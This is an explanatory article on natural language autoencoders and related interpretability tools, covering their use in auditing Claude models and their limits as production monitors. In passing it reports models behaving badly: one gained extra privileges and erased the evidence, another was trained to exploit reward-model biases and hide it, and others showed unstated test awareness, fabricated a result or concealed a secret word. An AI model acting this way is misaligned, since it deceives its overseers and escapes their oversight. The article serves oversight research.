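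### A couplet about a rabbit

Suppose Claude Opus 4.6 has to complete a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Earlier research on a smaller Claude model had found that it was already considering "rabbit" as a rhyme when it reached the end of the first line. An NLA examines that moment as follows:

- The researchers copy the hidden state at the line break, from a layer about two thirds of the way up the model.
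- They insert it into the verbaliser, a retrained copy of Claude, in the place where the numbers for a word would normally go. A fixed prompt asks for a description.
- The verbaliser writes four or five snippets. Here they describe playful verse about an animal and predict an ending with "rabbit" or "habit".
- The reconstructor reads the snippets and outputs its estimate of the original hidden state. It is another copy of Claude, cut off at the layer the state came from.

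In training, which uses large amounts of other text, software compares the original numbers (h) with the rebuilt ones (r):

error = (h₁ − r₁)² + (h₂ − r₂)² + (h₃ − r₃)² + …

Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce this error. It also uses reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to small errors.

The researchers score each NLA by the share of variation in the hidden states that it recovers. They divide the reconstructor's average error by the error from always guessing the average hidden state, then subtract the result from 1. Errors of 0.3 and 1.0, for example, give a score of 0.7. The Claude NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so they lost 20 to 40 percent of the variation, but the score doesn't measure whether the lost part mattered.

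This training does not require readable English. When the researchers started with plain copies of Claude, the verbaliser produced nonsense because it had never received a hidden state in place of a word. They therefore first trained both models on summaries of the text leading up to each hidden state. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries, following a prompt to imagine what a model reading that text would be thinking about. This alone brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. The later training penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from the style it had learned.

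### Turning the rabbit into a mouse

A description of a planned rhyme could be just a good guess by the verbaliser. To test this possibility, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They used the reconstructor to turn both versions into hidden states and subtracted one from the other. They then scaled the difference and added it to Claude's hidden state at the line break.

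When the edit was strong enough, Claude stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One completion read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole hidden state with the rebuilt "mouse" version had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, for which the researchers had an NLA at the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

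The edit had put the word "mouse" into the description, so it might just have made Claude more likely to say "mouse". In an experiment that avoided this problem, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number but included a scoring formula that rewarded even ones. Opus nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA descriptions did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and applied the difference in the same way, Opus gave odd numbers much more often. This is better evidence that the description had picked up something that influenced the choice. However, the behaviour depended on the size of the reward in the formula, and it apparently doesn't occur at all in the version of the model that Anthropic's customers use.

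### Auditing Claude

Anthropic used NLAs when it examined Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that mentioned vodka, the model replied in Russian. The NLA descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and Opus still replied in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne", so the word did not explain the switch. They saw the same early signs in transcripts that switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. This made them suspect faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. That hypothesis could easily have been wrong, but they searched the training data and found such examples.

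They also used NLAs to look for cases in which Opus recognised a test without writing that it had. For each transcript, they took hidden states from 50 random positions in the model's response and counted the transcript as test-aware if any of the descriptions mentioned an evaluation. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts were test-aware by this measure. In seven of those, Opus never mentioned a test in writing. The method also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations.

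In one of the 16 evaluations, which tests whether the model will blackmail an engineer, the NLA did worse than reading the text. Opus sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but its responses were thousands of tokens long, and the 50 positions usually missed that remark. Even the descriptions of hidden states right next to the remark didn't mention it. An auditor therefore can't conclude that a model suspected nothing just because the descriptions don't mention suspicion.

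In the most demanding trial, an AI agent had to find out what was wrong with a version of Haiku 3.5 that researchers had deliberately corrupted. They had trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the programs that score an AI's answers during training. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. For example, it would add chocolate to recipes because, according to the study, reward models scored recipes with chocolate higher. With an NLA, the agent could identify the cause without seeing any of the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. Some of the NLA's descriptions named the Oxford study.

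The result depended heavily on the choice of layer. The successful NLA read a layer just below the middle of the model, where earlier research had found signs of the bias. Explanations from NLAs at the usual depth, two thirds of the way up, mentioned individual biases but never the idea of exploiting a reward model. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) has since introduced a version that reads 28 layers at once. In tests on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, this version was better at reporting concepts that appeared mainly in early layers.

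### Invented detail

The verbaliser's account of the rabbit couplet included a heading, "Foolish poetry!", and a request for help with a poem, neither of which was in the prompt. NLAs invent details like these at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat throughout training.

The invented details are usually related to the real subject. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a relevant historical source that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were true more often than names, quotations and other specifics. A claim was also more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. They therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes and put little weight on any single statement.

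Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce the invented claims. For the last 50 rounds of training, they used another model to check each description against the text, rewarding claims it confirmed and penalising claims it showed were false. Accuracy improved substantially, but when they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges.

This remedy works only for claims about the text, such as whether the prompt contains a particular heading. An auditor can't use it to check whether the model meant to deceive anyone. Bazzani and Mossing mention an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that devised a way to gain extra privileges on a computer system and then removed the evidence. The NLA descriptions presented the cleanup as an attempt to avoid detection. METR got similar evidence of motive in the Hugging Face case from reasoning the agents had written themselves,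 whereas the NLA descriptions come from a separate model that sometimes makes things up.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

A high rebuilding score doesn't show whether such a claim is true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives the example of a description that says a hidden state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be all the reconstructor needs to find the right numbers. In that case, the claim about softening bad news could be false without lowering the score. Replacing it with a claim that the model was estimating the reader's social class would lower the score only if the new wording moved the rebuilt numbers further from the original.

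Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own results support this argument. They deleted individual claims about the text and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did the most damage, which is reassuring, but deleting false claims about a related subject did more damage than deleting false claims about an unrelated one. The related false claims evidently helped the reconstructor because they were close to the right subject.

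Besides using the score, Anthropic's researchers confirmed the Russian hypothesis from training data and tested the rhyme by changing it. Šekrst and Geld accept these checks but say they are easiest for ordinary behaviour. If a model has a hidden aim that nobody planted, there may be no training document to find. They also read the reward experiment more cautiously than Anthropic does. It shows that the state influences the choice of number, but the state might be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or just a tendency towards certain answers. Similarly, a state that Anthropic reads as awareness of being tested might only represent the fact that a prompt looks artificial.

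For some purposes, that distinction won't matter. If changing "avoid detection" to "tidy up" in a description made a model stop deleting logs, an overseer would have good reason to worry, however philosophers classified the state. But someone has to run that experiment, because the description alone can't show whether the change would have that effect.

More training doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse. Bazzani and Mossing tracked the NLA's results on several tests during training, and all of them improved over the first 100 rounds. After that, the NLA got worse at conveying when a book was written and at naming the mathematics behind an answer, even though its rebuilding score kept rising. Because a description has limited space, training may replace a fact that auditors want with one that helps recover more of the numbers.

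Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that enough optimisation would eventually turn the descriptions into a private code, in which words no longer mean what they appear to mean. In Anthropic's early runs without the preparatory summaries, the text sometimes became garbled while the rebuilding score rose. But the finished NLAs showed little sign of this. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their order or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the useful information was in their ordinary meaning.

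This is why Redwood Research doesn't count strongly optimised NLA descriptions as readable text when it measures opaque serial depth. NLA training directly rewards packing hidden numbers into words, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results and doesn't predictably turn its words into a code for something else. The rule is meant for models that reason through such descriptions, so it doesn't count against using an NLA in an audit, where the model never reads them.

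### Asking a question instead

A description of a hidden state might not mention what an overseer wants to know. *LatentQA* introduced a different kind of activation verbaliser, which answers open-ended questions about a hidden state. In December 2025, Anthropic published related work on models called activation oracles. An overseer could ask an oracle whether the monitored model's hidden state represents the situation as a test.

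These models learn from questions with known answers. In an example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user tells a chatbot to construct a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics in its next response. The researchers extract a hidden state from the conversation and ask how the assistant engages the user. The correct answer, which they know from the instruction, is that it presents paradoxes about quantum mechanics. The approach is limited to properties that researchers can set up in this way, which excludes motives they haven't thought of.

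Questions also give the answering model clues it can use to guess. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalisers into oracles, rewording a question could change the scores by 10 percentage points in either direction. One oracle, asked about a model's response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, invented a story about users choosing a brand name because it was easy to remember. If an oracle answers yes when asked whether a model is being deceptive, that is weaker evidence than an NLA description that mentions deception unprompted, for the reason Ericsson and Simon gave about naming a subgoal and asking someone to confirm it.

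The simplest approach is to ask the model about its own state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, published by Anthropic in October 2025, Jack Lindsey added the numerical pattern for a concept to a model's hidden states and found that the model could sometimes report which concept it was. Lindsey could check the model's answers against the concept that had been added, much as the experimenters in the photograph study knew which face people had chosen.

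Bazzani and Mossing later adapted the test for NLAs, using 58 concepts. Their multi-layer NLA found the injected concept more reliably than the standard NLA, partly because they injected the concepts at layer 12 and the standard NLA reads only layer 24.

| Method | What supplies the correct answer | How someone could notice an error |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language autoencoder | The hidden state, which the reconstructor has to rebuild | Check claims about the text against the transcript. Test claims about reasoning by changing the hidden state. |
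| LatentQA and activation oracles | Questions whose answers researchers know from an instruction or similar source | Compare the reply with the known answer. In a new case, reword the question and see whether the reply changes. |
| The model's own report | Nothing in training. In the experiments, the concept that the researcher added | The model names the wrong concept, or names one when the researcher added nothing. |

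An injected concept is unusually easy to test because it is isolated and known in advance. A model that can name one may still be unable to explain a decision it reached in the ordinary way, and a deceptive model might choose not to. A model that answers a follow-up question can also reread the whole conversation and infer what it should have been thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that an NLA has less opportunity to do this, because it sees only a single hidden state. They also expect a verbaliser to be more honest than the model it reads, because its training rewards it for conveying as much as possible. That's plausible, but they haven't tested it on a model that was trying to deceive its verbaliser. Some things may also be impossible for any verbaliser to put into words. A model with a planted backdoor, meaning a secret trigger for bad behaviour, may be unable to name the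 trigger even when other methods can detect it.

### What caused the answer

Overseers often need to know what caused a model's answer as well as what its hidden states represented. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether NLA descriptions reveal causes, using multiple-choice questions. They showed Qwen3-8B 30 questions with the correct option marked by a small square, then one with the square next to a wrong option. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the square and checked whether the answer changed. A judge read the NLA's description of the hidden state at that square and had to decide whether the square had caused the wrong answer.

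Scores on this test stopped improving after the first 100 rounds of training, and reading more layers didn't help. Other researchers found that NLAs were no better than the transcript alone at predicting how a change to the prompt would affect a model's behaviour. The hidden state may not contain that information, because it reflects what the model is processing at that moment and needn't record what the model would have answered in different circumstances. Changing the prompt and running the model again is an easier way to find that out.

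### Reasoning over many hidden steps

Anthropic's audit offers some evidence that an NLA can follow a calculation the model never writes down, which is the ability that matters for latent reasoning. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to use a software tool to solve a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had altered the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions indicated that Opus had worked out the answer before the tool replied and then relied on its own result. The researchers confirmed this by tracing the influence of individual features inside the model, and found one for numbers ending in 91 that was active while Opus was still reading the question.

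Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B maths problems and told it to answer immediately with just a number. They applied the NLA to the last token before the answer. A judge then decided whether the NLA's description named a suitable technique, such as Vieta's formulas, which relate an equation's solutions to its coefficients. The test is lenient because the judge checked only whether the technique was plausible for the problem and the answer, so a verbaliser that recognised the type of problem could pass by guessing. A stricter test, following Nisbett and Wilson, would check whether the verbaliser did better than an observer who had seen only the question.

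None of these experiments tested a looped model or one that uses continuous thoughts, so they provide no direct evidence about long chains of latent reasoning, but there are reasons to expect difficulties. The preparatory summaries describe the text before each hidden state, which assumes that this text is a fair guide to what the model is thinking. After several hundred continuous thoughts, it might be a poor guide. Auditors would also lose their easiest check for invented details, comparing the description with the transcript. And they would need many more descriptions, since a looped model produces new hidden states on every loop.

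However, an NLA doesn't need labelled steps, an advantage over the methods that worked on Coconut's arithmetic. A developer could train one on the continuous thoughts themselves and measure how well it rebuilds them from its descriptions. A more useful test, adapted from the one Engels and colleagues ran on DiffusionGemma, would replace each thought with a version rebuilt from a paraphrase of its description and check whether the model still solved the problem.

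### Cost and production monitors

An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each hidden state it describes. Covering every position in a 10,000-token transcript therefore takes about 5 million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts. Describing 1,000 continuous thoughts would take about 500,000 tokens. Training also takes a lot of compute, with the main stage for Gemma-3-27B running for a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

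Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of descriptions by averaging groups of neighbouring hidden states and describing each average. With groups of 64, the 10,000-token transcript would need about 157 descriptions, or fewer than 80,000 tokens. Averaging makes brief signals harder to detect. A secret word that a model had learned to conceal showed up mainly at the start of its reply, and larger groups hid it. Averaging helped when the signal lasted longer. In another test, Qwen invented a result after a broken tool made a clerical task impossible. The descriptions revealed the fabrication more often as the groups grew, until the groups became longer than the invented passage.

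In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason was that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A full account of a model's mechanisms has proved hard to get, while translating its internal activity into text is going well. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey writes that they aren't yet reliable enough to be the primary line of defence.

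That seems the right place for them given the experiments. A monitor that flags suspicious transcripts can be useful even if it is wrong fairly often, as long as a person or another method checks the result. It would have to be more reliable than that to clear a model of wrongdoing, and the blackmail test shows how easily an NLA can miss a suspicion that the model had written down.

### Who can use the tools

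Running an NLA requires the model's hidden states, and training one normally starts from a copy of the model. Outsiders can do both with open models. Anthropic has released its code and several trained NLAs, and the website Neuronpedia lets people try them in a browser. Other groups have begun to use the method, as in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which had funding from the Novo Nordisk Foundation and a Danish ministry. An NLA seems to keep working on fine-tuned versions of the model it was trained for, so one released NLA might work on many variants of an open model.

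For a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra, outside researchers would depend on the developer to give them access or run the tool for them. The public interface isn't enough, because it returns only text.

The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in didn't get that far, even inside OpenAI's offices. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that METR's 91-page report never uses the words "activation" or "interpretability". If the agents had reasoned in hidden states, the investigators would have had no reasoning to read and, with the main model unavailable, no way to recover it. Keeping a copy of the model would have avoided this. Saving the hidden states would also have helped. For one layer of a model with 4,000 numbers per state, the states for a million tokens would take up about 8 gigabytes.
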